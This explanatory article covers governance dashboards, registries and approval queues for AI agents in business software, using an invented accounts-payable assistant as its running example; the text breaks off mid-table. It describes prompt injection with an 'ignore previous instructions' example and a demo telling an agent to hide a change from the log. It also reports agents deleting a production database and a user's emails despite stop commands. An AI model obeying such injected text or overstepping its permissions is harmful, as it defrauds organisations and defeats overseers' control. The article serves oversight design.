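# Governance dashboards for AI assistants in business software

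## AI assistants in business software and the people who supervise them

An AI assistant in business software is an AI model that can act inside an organisation's applications as well as answer questions about them. It can read a customer's record, send an email, change an entry in a database or prepare a payment. Vendors usually call such a system an "agent". A governance dashboard is a set of screens for supervising these assistants. Staff use it to look up which assistants the organisation has, approve or reject pending actions, read the records of past work and correct what an assistant has stored.

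Such screens became necessary when AI models began to take actions as well as answer questions. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it, whereas a wrong payment goes out even if nobody reads what the model wrote. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article about halting AI systems, distinguishes the two kinds of system by whether they have direct access to tools. A tool is an operation the assistant can call, such as reading an invoice or sending an email. The article also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. At the lowest level, a system only proposes actions for a person to approve. At higher levels, it completes well-defined subtasks alone or hands control back when it meets something unexpected. At the highest, it runs continuously, subject only to a human override. An assistant's autonomy can vary by task, because an organisation can let it read invoices freely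 and still hold back every payment.

### How an assistant works

A run is one piece of work by an assistant, from the trigger to the final result. The trigger may be an incoming email, a request from an employee or a fixed time. For example, OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents* describes assistants that produce recurring reports on a schedule. The model then works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the task is complete or the assistant needs a person's input.

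In this loop, the assistant acts by calling a tool. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a tool call (the name of an operation and the values to use), the surrounding software checks whether the assistant has permission and then carries out the call through a connector. A connector is the link between the assistant and another application, including the credentials it uses. The result returns to the model as text, and the model plans its next step. Much of the supervision depends on the surrounding software, since it can hold back, reject or record a call regardless of what the model has written. Some assistants also store information from one run for use in later runs, called a memory entry. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* lists persistent memory among the features of OpenAI's product.

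Anthropic illustrates the loop with an expense claim. Its model Claude reads photographs of receipts, extracts the amounts, sorts them into categories and submits them. If the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit, Claude might ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. Nobody scripted that step, so nobody could have checked it in advance. Anthropic also distinguishes four components that together determine an assistant's behaviour: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it (the "harness"), the tools, and the environment in which it runs. An assistant with a well-trained model is still risky if one of its tools is too permissive, so a supervisor who knows only which model is running knows little about how the assistant will behave.

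Microsoft distinguishes assistants that act on behalf of a particular user, such as one that sorts an employee's inbox, from assistants that have their own credentials and permissions, such as one that sorts support tickets in the background. Assistants of the second kind do not act for a particular employee, so the organisation has to name someone who is accountable for what they do.

### The accounts-payable assistant

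A company's accounts-payable department, which pays its suppliers, might use an AI assistant to handle 1,000 invoices a day. Each invoice arrives by email and triggers a run. The assistant reads the invoice, extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account and the order number, and compares these with the purchase order. If the supplier has moved, the assistant edits the supplier record. If the amounts disagree, it emails the supplier. If everything matches, it prepares the payment. It may also store a memory entry, for instance that one supplier always bills freight separately.

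The company is invented, but assistants of this kind are on sale. Microsoft offers a Payables Agent in Business Central, its business-management software. The agent watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches each invoice to a known vendor, suggests how to book each line and drafts a purchase invoice for a person to approve. Microsoft sets it up as a user with access only to the parts of the product it needs. Microsoft also recommends a shared mailbox used only for this purpose, and notes that if suppliers do not write to it directly, employees see each invoice first and can spot possible fraud. The assistant in the running example can do more than draft invoices. Its power to edit supplier records deserves particular attention because one changed bank account number redirects every later payment to that supplier.

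### Four ways it can go wrong

The assistant can misunderstand the task. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. In accounts payable, an assistant might mistake a supplier's monthly statement of old invoices for a new invoice and prepare to pay them all again.

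An assistant can also understand the goal and do more than anyone asked. For example, an assistant told to clear a backlog of invoices that do not match the supplier records could edit the records until they match. Its permissions allow this, but the manager wanted to know whether the invoices or the records were correct. Permission settings alone cannot separate what an assistant is technically able to do from what the user meant it to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends that tools make this distinction.

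Prompt injection is an attack in which an assistant wrongly treats outside text, in a document, email or web page, as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing an instruction to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. An accounts-payable assistant is badly exposed because its job is to read documents from strangers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, describes a stage demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an assistant received a hidden instruction to set shipping to one dollar and leave the change out of the log. The instruction to leave the change out is a good reason to have the software, not the assistant, write the record of a run.

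Finally, the assistant may follow its instructions but work from faulty data or permissions. It might pay the wrong account because the supplier record was out of date, or reach payroll files because an administrator gave its connector access to the whole finance system. Lichtenberg also reports a story that ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told at the same event, in which an assistant with too much access ran into a credential error and deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The account comes from McDermott, who was selling a remedy, but no person can read and reject an action in that time unless the software holds it first.

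These failures combine. Anthropic notes that the more tools an assistant has, the more an attacker can do after a successful injection. Shavit and colleagues point out that even infrequent errors add up over long sequences of actions. If an assistant processes 1,000 invoices a day, with five tool calls each, and one call in a thousand is wrong, it makes about five errors a day.

### Five questions and the views that answer them

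A person who supervises the assistant needs answers to five questions, and a dashboard has a view for each.

| Question | View | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| What exists, and what may it do? | Registry | The assistant may prepare payments but not release them |
| What is it about to do? | Approval queue | A first payment to a new supplier is waiting for a decision |
| What did it do? | Run log | The assistant changed a bank account number after reading an email |
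| What did it decline or fail to do? | Refusal statistics | Thirty invoices ended without a result today, against ten on a usual day |
| What does it remember? | Memory view | A stored note links one supplier to separate freight bills |

The registry is the organisation's list of its assistants and their tools, with owners, permissions and versions. The approval queue holds approval requests, which are proposed actions that wait until someone approves or rejects them. The run log is the time-stamped record that the software writes during a run. Refusal statistics cover both refusals, in which the model declines a request, and blocks, in which a filter, permission rule or automatic reviewer outside the model stops it. An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that allows or blocks proposed actions in place of a person. The memory view shows stored entries, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic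 AI* (2026) recommends that users be able to edit them.

Investigating one incident can require all five. If a payment goes to a fraudster's account, the run log shows which email prompted the change of bank details, and the registry shows who let the assistant edit supplier records. The history of the approval queue shows whether anyone approved the payment. The refusal statistics may show that a filter stopped similar attempts in the days before. Unless somebody checks the memory view, the false account number may stay stored there after everyone thinks the matter is closed, and reappear in later runs.

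### Who uses the views

The administrator connects assistants to applications and sets their permissions, mostly from the registry. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes a separate role for this work, with access to the audit logs, session activity and AI settings. The process owner, here the head of accounts payable, manages the business process, decides what the assistant should do and answers for the result. The reviewer, a payables clerk in this company, decides approval requests. The security team looks for attacks and misused credentials and can cut off an assistant's access. The auditor, who is not involved in the daily work, later checks the run logs to see whether the company followed its own rules and the law.

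Microsoft (2026) divides the work somewhat differently: the IT department keeps track of ownership and tools, the security team contains risk, and business leaders look at cost and return. None of these groups includes the clerk who can tell an odd invoice from an ordinary one. Yet most of the errors in the running example concern suppliers and orders, and an IT administrator is unlikely to recognise them. In a small company one person may hold several roles, but it is unwise for the person who grants the assistant a permission to be the only one who reviews its use. Accountants separate setting up a supplier from releasing the payment for the same reason.

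### Approving each action, or watching and stepping in

A person can approve each action before the assistant takes it, or follow the assistant's work and intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic's products let users choose whether to always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. A user might let Claude read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation.

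At one minute per invoice, a person needs 16 hours and 40 minutes to approve 1,000 invoices, which is more than two full working days. Approving everything may not be very safe either. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions make each one quickly and consider it less, and Anthropic has found that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, addresses this by showing users the whole plan for approval before work begins.

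Users of Claude Code also shift of their own accord from approving each action to monitoring the work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the tool work without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5 to about 9 per cent of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users catch as many errors as they would by approving each step. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, which could also explain some of the shift to automatic approval. The users are also mostly writing software, where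 a bad change is often easier to undo than a payment.

Reversibility is probably the best guide to which actions should wait for approval. Shavit and colleagues argue that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sends high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence actions to a person. Under that rule, the accounts-payable assistant may match invoices to orders unattended but must wait for approval before making payments or changing bank details. Emails to suppliers are external and irreversible, but holding every routine query for approval would fill the queue.

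Monitoring an assistant is of little use if the reviewer cannot intervene, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop actions or roll them back. Stopping an assistant does not undo what it has already done. Shavit and colleagues describe an assistant that someone switches off after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. Similarly, if a clerk halts the accounts-payable assistant after it has edited a supplier record but before it prepares the payment, the record stays edited.

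Both approaches react to the assistant. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to agentic systems, whether in real time or afterwards, has structural limits, and that people should set rules, constraints and escalation conditions before the work starts. In accounts payable, such a rule might hold every first payment to a new bank account for review. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* set limits in advance, follow the work as it happens and review results afterwards, with more or less care depending on risk, trust and time pressure. Even with written rules, a reviewer has to decide the cases they escalate.

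### From proposals to products

Most of these ideas predate the products. In their 2023 paper for OpenAI, Shavit and colleagues proposed human approval for high-stakes actions, a ledger of everything the assistant has done, a second AI model to monitor the first, and a way for the user to switch the assistant off at any time. They left open how to stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined identifiers for AI agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs, including logs of how an agent manages its memory. They also suggested an "agent card" that records the underlying system, the tools and permissions, and the people responsible, much as a registry entry does now. They looked beyond any one company's software and wanted regulators and the public, too, to be able to learn where such systems are in use and who is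 using them.

Products soon followed. ServiceNow (2025) launched its AI Control Tower on 6 May 2025. GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* followed on 28 October, and Microsoft announced Agent 365 on 18 November. GitHub made its controls generally available on 26 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) appeared on 22 April, and Microsoft opened Agent 365 to all commercial customers on 1 May. On 5 May, ServiceNow announced that it had expanded Control Tower, originally a monitoring tool, to cover discovery, governance, security and cost as well (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

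Microsoft says organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by 17 November 2026. An agent can be registered without anyone monitoring it.

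## Registries of assistants and their tools

A registry holds one record for each assistant, and products fill in different parts of it. Microsoft's Agent 365 automatically collects an agent's owner, source platform, lifecycle state and intended users, as well as where people can use it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). A details tab adds capabilities, data sources and custom actions, according to Microsoft's *Agent registry*. Snowflake, which makes software for storing and analysing business data, focuses on data exposure. Its *AI Governance* describes a list of the data objects each agent has accessed, how many of them are sensitive, and when somebody last invoked the agent. The record below combines these kinds of fields for the accounts-payable assistant.

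| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | "AP assistant", with its own account in the company's directory |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments |
| Model | Provider, name and exact version of the model |
| Connectors | Invoice mailbox; accounting system |
| Tools | Read invoice, read purchase order, email supplier, edit supplier address, change bank account, prepare payment, store memory entry |
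| Data reached | Invoices, orders and supplier records, including bank details |
| Permissions | Changing a bank account needs approval; releasing a payment is forbidden |
| Version | 14, with the date and author of the last change |
| Last use | Today, 09:42 |

An assistant's identity is both its name in the registry and an account that other software recognises. Microsoft now gives agents from connected platforms an identity in Entra, its directory of users, so that staff can tell them apart from people and revoke their access. GitLab, which makes software for developers, recommends linking each agent's identity to the person who requested the action and checking both before granting access. This suits an assistant that works at an employee's request better than the accounts-payable assistant, which starts work when a supplier's email arrives.

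Staff can compare an assistant's behaviour with its recorded purpose. If that purpose doesn't involve employment contracts and the assistant opens some, an administrator can see that something is wrong, even if the assistant's permissions allow it to open them.

Connectors and tools need separate entries because a connector often carries more access than the tools use. The credentials for the accounting system might allow the assistant to release payments, even though it has no tool for doing so. If someone later added such a tool, nothing else would prevent the assistant from releasing them. A careful record's data field lists both the data the assistant may open and the data it has opened. Snowflake lists data that agents have accessed, so an assistant that could open the payroll files but never has would not appear next to them.

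### How records arise

Agents that employees build with Microsoft Foundry, Copilot Studio or Agent Builder enter Agent 365 automatically, according to Microsoft's *Connect existing agents*. For Foundry, a platform for developers, Microsoft's *Agent 365 integration* specifies that published agents appear. Microsoft shows administrators drafts only from Copilot Studio. A developer could therefore build an invoice assistant in Foundry and try it on real invoices before any administrator sees it in the registry.

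Developers can register other assistants through a programming interface. For assistants on other companies' clouds, an administrator can synchronise the registry. According to Microsoft, this feature was in preview in June 2026 for Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. The administrator named the connection, selected the platform and region, entered and validated credentials, and started the synchronisation. The screen then showed the date and status of the last run, the number of agents and any errors. Microsoft had left scheduled synchronisation to a later release, so the date of the last run was worth checking.

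The credentials for synchronisation also need protection. For Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft asked for a key with permission to list, invoke and delete agents, so a thief could use it to do more than read the inventory. In November 2026 Microsoft announced a way to connect to supported platforms without a stored key.

Automatic discovery covers assistants that nobody registered, such as a coding assistant that an employee installed on a laptop. Cloud Wars reports that the registry shows each one's publisher, number of devices and last scan date, and that an administrator can open a list of every device where a scan found the assistant. These fields show where the assistant is installed, but somebody still has to ask the employees what they use it for and what it can reach. The scan date is also easy to mistake for the date of last use.

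### Half a million agents in one company

Microsoft manages its own employees' agents with Agent 365. In November 2025, it reported having more than 100,000 of them. By March 2026 it could see more than 500,000, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*. Better discovery may account for part of the increase. The agents produced more than 65,000 responses a day, or roughly one per agent every eight days, so most of them probably did nothing on a typical day.

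Nobody can review that many records by hand. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Microsoft's administrators use rules, scripts and bulk actions to pick out agents by their permissions, connectors and usage patterns. When a new agent, Cowork, became the company's most widely used within weeks, the administrators took minutes to analyse session activity and locations for Cowork's 58,000 active users. The IT organisation still checks the automatically collected inventory for accuracy and resolves discrepancies with the product teams.

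Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026) points out that four Microsoft consoles each cover a different set of agents, so their totals do not match. For example, one counts published agents, while another includes drafts from a single platform. Orchestry is a vendor with an interest in the problem, but Microsoft itself warns of small differences between registry and usage figures, which come from separate systems. A company tracking its total from month to month should first write down which agents it counts.

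### Admitting a new assistant

When an employee submits an agent in Microsoft's system, it becomes a pending request that only an AI Administrator or Global Administrator can approve. This decides whether the organisation uses the agent at all, whereas the approval queue is for individual actions. The overview screen lists only the three newest pending requests, so an administrator who never opens the full list can miss older ones.

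Microsoft's training unit *Exercise 1* shows how to admit an IT helpdesk agent. The administrator chooses who may install the agent and who gets it pre-installed, applies a security template, reviews the permissions and publishes it. Trainees offer the agent to all users, keep the default template and select "Next" on the permissions page. That is enough for learning the interface, but an administrator who does the same with the accounts-payable assistant has admitted it without a review. The permissions page is the place to ask the head of accounts payable whether the assistant needs to edit supplier records at all, and to check whether its connector reaches other mailboxes.

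An organisation can reduce this work by deciding in advance who may build what. Under Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026), any employee may build agents that only retrieve information, and these get light governance. Agents that complete tasks or automate workflows get "advanced governance", and the most powerful building tools are for developers. An assistant that prepares payments belongs under advanced governance.

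### Assistants without owners

If an assistant has its own account, it may keep working after its owner leaves the company, while warnings go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

The Agent 365 overview screen shows how many agents have no owner, and an administrator can assign them a new one. According to Microsoft, the new owner can then edit and delete the agent and open any files the previous owner uploaded, while the previous owner loses all access. The administrator should check what those files contain, because the new owner may not have been allowed to see them before.

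Administrators can reassign shared agents only if the agents come from Agent Builder or Copilot Studio. They can also use a rule that transfers ownerless agents in bulk to the former owner's manager, which Pentyala (2026) demonstrates in *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* on a system with eight such agents. The rule covers only agents from Agent Builder and requires a manager to be listed in the directory. It does not ensure that the manager knows what the agents do, so someone who receives eight at once may not actually manage them.

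Microsoft deletes its employees' personal agents when they leave, but keeps team agents as long as it gets regular confirmation that someone is still accountable for them. Deleting the accounts-payable assistant when its owner leaves would be a poor rule, since 1,000 invoices would pile up on the first day. Naming a deputy in the assistant's record avoids the problem.

Microsoft's *Agent 365*, a set of presentation slides, also lists rules that expire inactive agents and block risky ones. An inactivity rule needs exceptions for assistants that run rarely, such as one that prepares the annual accounts. Blocking is a safer first step than deletion, because deleting an Agent Builder agent irreversibly removes its files, which an auditor may later want.

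### The history of a configuration

Someone investigating a payment made last month needs to know which tools and permissions the assistant had on that day, which a current record may not show. Snowflake provides a changelog, in preview, that lists each time someone created, altered or replaced an agent. Each entry gives the agent and its location, the time, the person, the operation and the details of the change, and staff can filter the list by any of the main fields.

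Suppose the accounts-payable assistant first changed a bank account number on 3 November. If the changelog shows that an administrator added the tool the previous evening, the investigator should ask about that decision before blaming the model. Snowflake's page does not require privileges on the individual agents, so an auditor can read their history without being able to alter them. The page also lists agents that lack governance tags, the labels organisations use to sort them. It covers only Snowflake's own agents, so if someone widens the assistant's rights inside the accounting system, the investigator has to find that change in the accounting system's records.

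### Permissions for each tool

Approving an agent without restricting its tools gives only coarse control. GitLab developed its tool rules because an agent approved for a project could call any of its tools, including destructive ones. GitLab released the rules in beta in version 19.1 in June 2026.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts tools into three categories and gives each a default mode:

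| Category | What the tool does | Default | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieves or displays information | Always Allow | Read an invoice |
| Write | Creates or modifies something | Always Ask | Change a bank account |
| Delete | Deletes or irreversibly removes something | Always Ask | Delete a supplier |

A tool set to "Always Allow" runs without asking the user. If it is set to "Always Ask", the software pauses until the user approves or rejects the call. An administrator can set a tool to "Always Deny", which hides it from the assistant. Hiding a tool is a strong protection against prompt injection, because an instruction in a fraudulent invoice cannot make the assistant use a tool that the software does not offer it.

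Administrators can set rules for a group and for a project within it. A project rule takes precedence but must be at least as strict as the group rule. If the finance group requires approval for changes to bank accounts, the accounts-payable project can forbid the changes but cannot allow them without approval. If the service that looks up the rules fails persistently, the agent receives no tools. This delays invoices, but the delay is usually a smaller problem than a day of unchecked payments.

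As of July 2026, GitLab's documentation contradicts itself on tools that have no rule. Under the default matrix, a write tool without a rule should require approval, but a later passage on the same page sets any tool without a rule to "Always Allow". An August entry in GitLab's issue tracker agrees with the matrix for sessions on users' own machines, where, without rules, read-only tools run and all others require approval. GitLab probably intends the matrix, but an administrator would do well to set an explicit rule for every write and delete tool and then test one.

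The July text also adds an exception for work that runs in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test software automatically. The rules have no effect on this unattended work, where an administrator might most want them. GitLab's developers have also recorded a case in which an error does not lead to the strict outcome described in the documentation.

The modes apply to whole tools, and the accounts-payable assistant has one tool for preparing all payments. "Always Ask" would produce up to 1,000 prompts a day, while "Always Allow" would let through a first payment to an unknown account. The company can split the tool in two, one for accounts it has paid before and one for new accounts, and require approval only for the second. The record above separates changing a bank account from editing an address for the same reason.

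### Why labelling tools is hard

These rules work only if each tool has the right label. A person can label the seven tools of the accounts-payable assistant in a few minutes, but large organisations have many more tools, and the list changes. Assistants often get tools from a tool server, a program that offers operations through a standard interface such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The assistant's software can fetch the server's current list of tools at any time, so a new one may appear after an administrator has admitted the assistant. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority checks that a tool's description covers all its effects.

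Yan tested whether a language model could do the labelling. Three people independently labelled 120 tools from a collection of 538 by what each tool does, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anyone or anything outside the user's own environment. A tool could have several action labels, such as "read" and "send". Like the people, the model saw each tool's name, description and input format. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. It reproduced the full set of human action labels for 69 per cent of those tools and got the main action right for 90 per cent.

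The gap between the two figures matters for permissions. For example, a tool might read an invoice and also mark it as paid. If a model labels the tool only "read", it has found the main action, but a rule about modifications will never apply to the tool. Under GitLab's defaults, the tool would run without a prompt. Labelling a harmless tool as dangerous leads instead to an unnecessary prompt or a blocked task.

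To measure the effect of wrong labels, Yan simulated a rule that forbids each category of action in turn. Using the model's labels, the rule missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 per cent of those it should have left alone. Asking a person whenever the model had low confidence cut the share of missed tools to 11 per cent but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7 per cent. The improvement was small because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so most of the wrong labels came with high confidence.

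The model also labelled ambiguous tools inconsistently. Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels across attempts. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time. If an organisation relabels its tools every night, a tool could need approval on Monday and run without it on Tuesday. Storing the label prevents this, but it also preserves a wrong label until somebody corrects it.

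Simpler methods did worse. Searching names and descriptions for words such as "delete" matched the full set of human labels for 43.3 per cent of the 120 tools, against 72.5 per cent for the model. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a model might do better on an ordinary catalogue. But the test contained no deliberately misleading descriptions, which an attacker would write. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It seems useful for a first draft that a person checks, starting with tools that can move money or change records.

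A correct action label may not show how sensitive the data is. For example, reading a supplier's bank details is a "read", which GitLab allows by default. Yan recorded data sensitivity separately for this reason, and the model's sensitivity labels matched people's for 77.8 per cent of the unseen tools.

### Lists that inform and lists that enforce

The registry entry for the accounts-payable assistant prohibits it from releasing payments. This prohibition takes effect only if software checks the entry before carrying out an action. Otherwise, the assistant's limits depend on its tools and its account's permissions in the accounting system.

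An allowlist specifies which tool servers an assistant may connect to, and the surrounding software refuses every other connection. Unlike a list of forbidden servers, it blocks servers that nobody in the company has heard of. Microsoft's settings for Researcher, one of its own agents, offer a similar choice for websites: all of them, only those on a list, or all except those on a list. In July 2026, GitLab added a comparable control that lets an administrator lock GitLab's AI features off for chosen parts of an organisation. A server on an allowlist can still add tools later. To guard against this, software can compare the server's current tools with those an administrator approved and hold back any new ones.

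A registry that only lists assistants does not stop unregistered ones. A company can stop them more easily when they need something it controls, such as access to its accounting system. If that system accepts connections only from accounts listed in the registry, an unregistered assistant with its own credentials cannot edit a supplier record. An assistant that uses an employee's login still can, so the company also needs to search devices for unregistered assistants.

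When Microsoft replaced an older programming interface for registering agents, its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned administrators that agents registered only through the old interface would stop functioning unless someone registered them again before 15 June 2026. The drawback of such enforcement is that a useful assistant can stop working because someone missed a notice.

Some controls restrict an agent less than an administrator might expect. According to Microsoft, blocking an agent built in SharePoint or Foundry affects only its availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. An accounts-payable assistant built in Foundry and triggered by supplier emails might therefore continue to process invoices after an administrator blocks it. The security team should also disable the assistant's account and then check that no new runs begin.

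An outdated entry in a list kept for information wastes an investigator's time, for instance by naming an owner who has left, whereas one in an allowlist keeps access open. If a supplier of tools closes down and its server's address stays on the allowlist, whoever registers that address next can offer tools to the assistant.

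## How an approval queue holds, routes and releases actions

Suppose a packaging supplier emails an invoice with a note that it has changed banks. The accounts-payable assistant sees that the account number differs from the one on file and calls the tool for changing a bank account. Making the change would send money to a fraudster if the note is fake, but ignoring a genuine note would send it to a closed account. The email alone can't show whether the note is genuine, so the change goes to the approval queue for a clerk to decide.

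### One request from proposal to outcome

The assistant's call contains the supplier's number and the new account number. A company rule requires approval for changes to bank accounts, so the surrounding software creates an approval request and leaves the supplier record unchanged.

The run may now have to wait overnight, so the software saves its state, including the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and the exact pending call. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers sample code for an expense approval workflow. The workflow checks the claim, reports that it is awaiting approval, waits up to seven days and logs the approver's name before processing the claim. The software continues to process other invoices in their own runs, but the packaging supplier's invoice has to wait because paying it means choosing between two accounts.

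The request then needs a reviewer. ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* describes a "Supervised by" field that names the only person who can answer the assistant's questions, although others can see them. This makes responsibility clear, but the request stalls if that person is on leave. A shared queue avoids the problem, provided the software locks each request while a clerk works on it. The prototype queue in Deutsche Telekom's *Agentic Hub* shows each request's risk, deadline and estimated business impact, so staff can take an urgent request before an older one.

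*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that a request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the run history. For the packaging supplier, the clerk would see the old and new account numbers, the assistant's explanation, the total of the unpaid invoices and the email that started the run. The clerk then phones the supplier on the number already on file, because the one in the email may belong to the fraudster.

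If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk approves it. Before making the stored call, the software should check that the record still contains the old account number the clerk saw, since a colleague may have edited it. If the supplier confirms the new bank but the assistant has misread a digit, the clerk edits the request. The software should keep both versions and record the clerk as the author of the second. If the supplier knows nothing about a new bank, the clerk rejects the request.

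The model receives the outcome as the result of its tool call. If the result of a rejected action is only "failed", the model may treat it as a network error and try again, or try another route, such as entering the new account number on the payment itself. A better message includes the fact that a person rejected the change, the reason, and an instruction to keep the existing account and hold the invoice. The model can still fail to follow that instruction, so the approval rule has to cover every tool that can redirect money. Limiting repeated calls also helps, and Chen's *AI Agent tools* describes a ServiceNow setting that caps how many times a tool can run.

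Models also sometimes mishandle an approval. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether models ask before acting, then continues the conversation with an approval, a denial or an approval with a modification. In its tests, most model families carried out exactly what the user had approved, but some Claude and GPT-OSS models asked again after an approval. Software that executes the stored call itself does not depend on the model to repeat the call correctly.

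### A gate outside the model

Telling an assistant to ask first is not a reliable substitute for an approval queue. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", relied on such an instruction in February 2026 when using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting her emails anyway. Her screenshot shows four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the first asking what it was doing and the others telling it to stop, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it deleted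 hundreds of emails.

Yue had used the same instruction successfully on a small test inbox. She says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Yan cites the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may intervene too late. If the software had held every call to the delete tool, losing the instruction would not have mattered. Like the instruction, Yue's messages telling the model to stop could work only if it obeyed them.

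Models usually ask for approval when a written policy requires it. In *DelegationBench*, they acted without the required approval in 2 of 600 cases. At that rate, an accounts-payable assistant that proposes 160 actions requiring approval each day would act without it about every other day. Prompt injection could also make the model skip the request for approval, but it cannot change a rule in the software.

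It is not always obvious whether a product has such a gate. For an agent that looks after systems on its Azure cloud, Microsoft distinguishes operations on Azure infrastructure, where the system enforces approval gates, from other actions. Creatio, which makes business software, lets administrators write a policy that requires approval for a tool, but new policies start in "Observe" mode, which logs calls without blocking them. Creatio recommends this mode as a trial before switching to "Enforce". If an administrator forgets to switch, changes to bank accounts will be logged but can still go through without approval. The simplest check is to tell the assistant, in a test system, to change a bank account without asking, and the gate doesn't work if the change goes through.

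### Approval of one exact action

An approval is of little use if the action can change afterwards. If a clerk approves "update the packaging supplier's bank details" and the software then asks the model to write the call again, the model might produce a different account number. The software should therefore store the call, show the clerk its values, and execute that same call once the clerk approves it.

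European payment rules require the authentication code for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and any change to either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this to AI agents, and argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

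One gateway calculates a digest of each call, a short code that changes if any value in the call changes. After the user's phone signs the digest, the gateway executes only the stored call, once, before the approval expires. If the agent submits different values, nothing runs. A compromised agent can also misdescribe the action, so the phone shows the values from the stored call and labels the agent's explanation as untrusted.

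Software kits for building agents often don't ensure that an approved action runs unchanged and only once. Kodathala and colleagues could measure whether the approved action stayed fixed for eight approval mechanisms. It did in three, partly did in one, and could change before execution in the other four. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state of the run could also make the action run twice on one approval, so a company that restores a run after a crash could pay the same invoice again. These are the kits' default mechanisms, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

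An approval should also expire after a set time, even if the stored call has not changed. If a clerk approves a payment on Monday and a connector fault delays it until Thursday, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime.

### When nobody answers

ServiceNow's *Ask for Approval action* describes an approval step for automated workflows in general, separate from the supervised mode for AI agents. In its example, the software sends a request to a manager and approves it automatically if the manager has not approved or rejected it within one business day. ServiceNow also creates requests for inactive users by default, so that workflows keep running. If a builder copied the example for changes to bank accounts, a request to a manager who had left the company would be approved after one business day without anyone having seen it. The step can instead reject or cancel the request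 at the due date, and a builder should choose one of these options for anything that moves money.

AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable, and recommends a time limit after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the software falls back to a safe default. For the packaging supplier, the software might alert a second clerk after 30 minutes and the head of accounts payable after two hours. At the end of the next working day, the request would expire, leaving the old account number on file and the invoice on hold. A supplier that really had changed banks would then be paid late. The log should record "expired" separately from "rejected", since many expired requests suggest that the company has too few reviewers.

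Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This treats silence as consent, which is reasonable for adding a label to an invoice, where little is lost if nobody looks. A clerk can also reverse a change of bank account by restoring the old number, but may not be able to recover a payment made in the meantime. AWS has a separate "notify" tier for medium-risk actions, which proceed while an operator is notified.

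### What ServiceNow, OpenAI and AWS provide

ServiceNow and OpenAI sell products, whereas the AWS page is advice on how to build an approval system.

| | ServiceNow | OpenAI workspace agents | AWS guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
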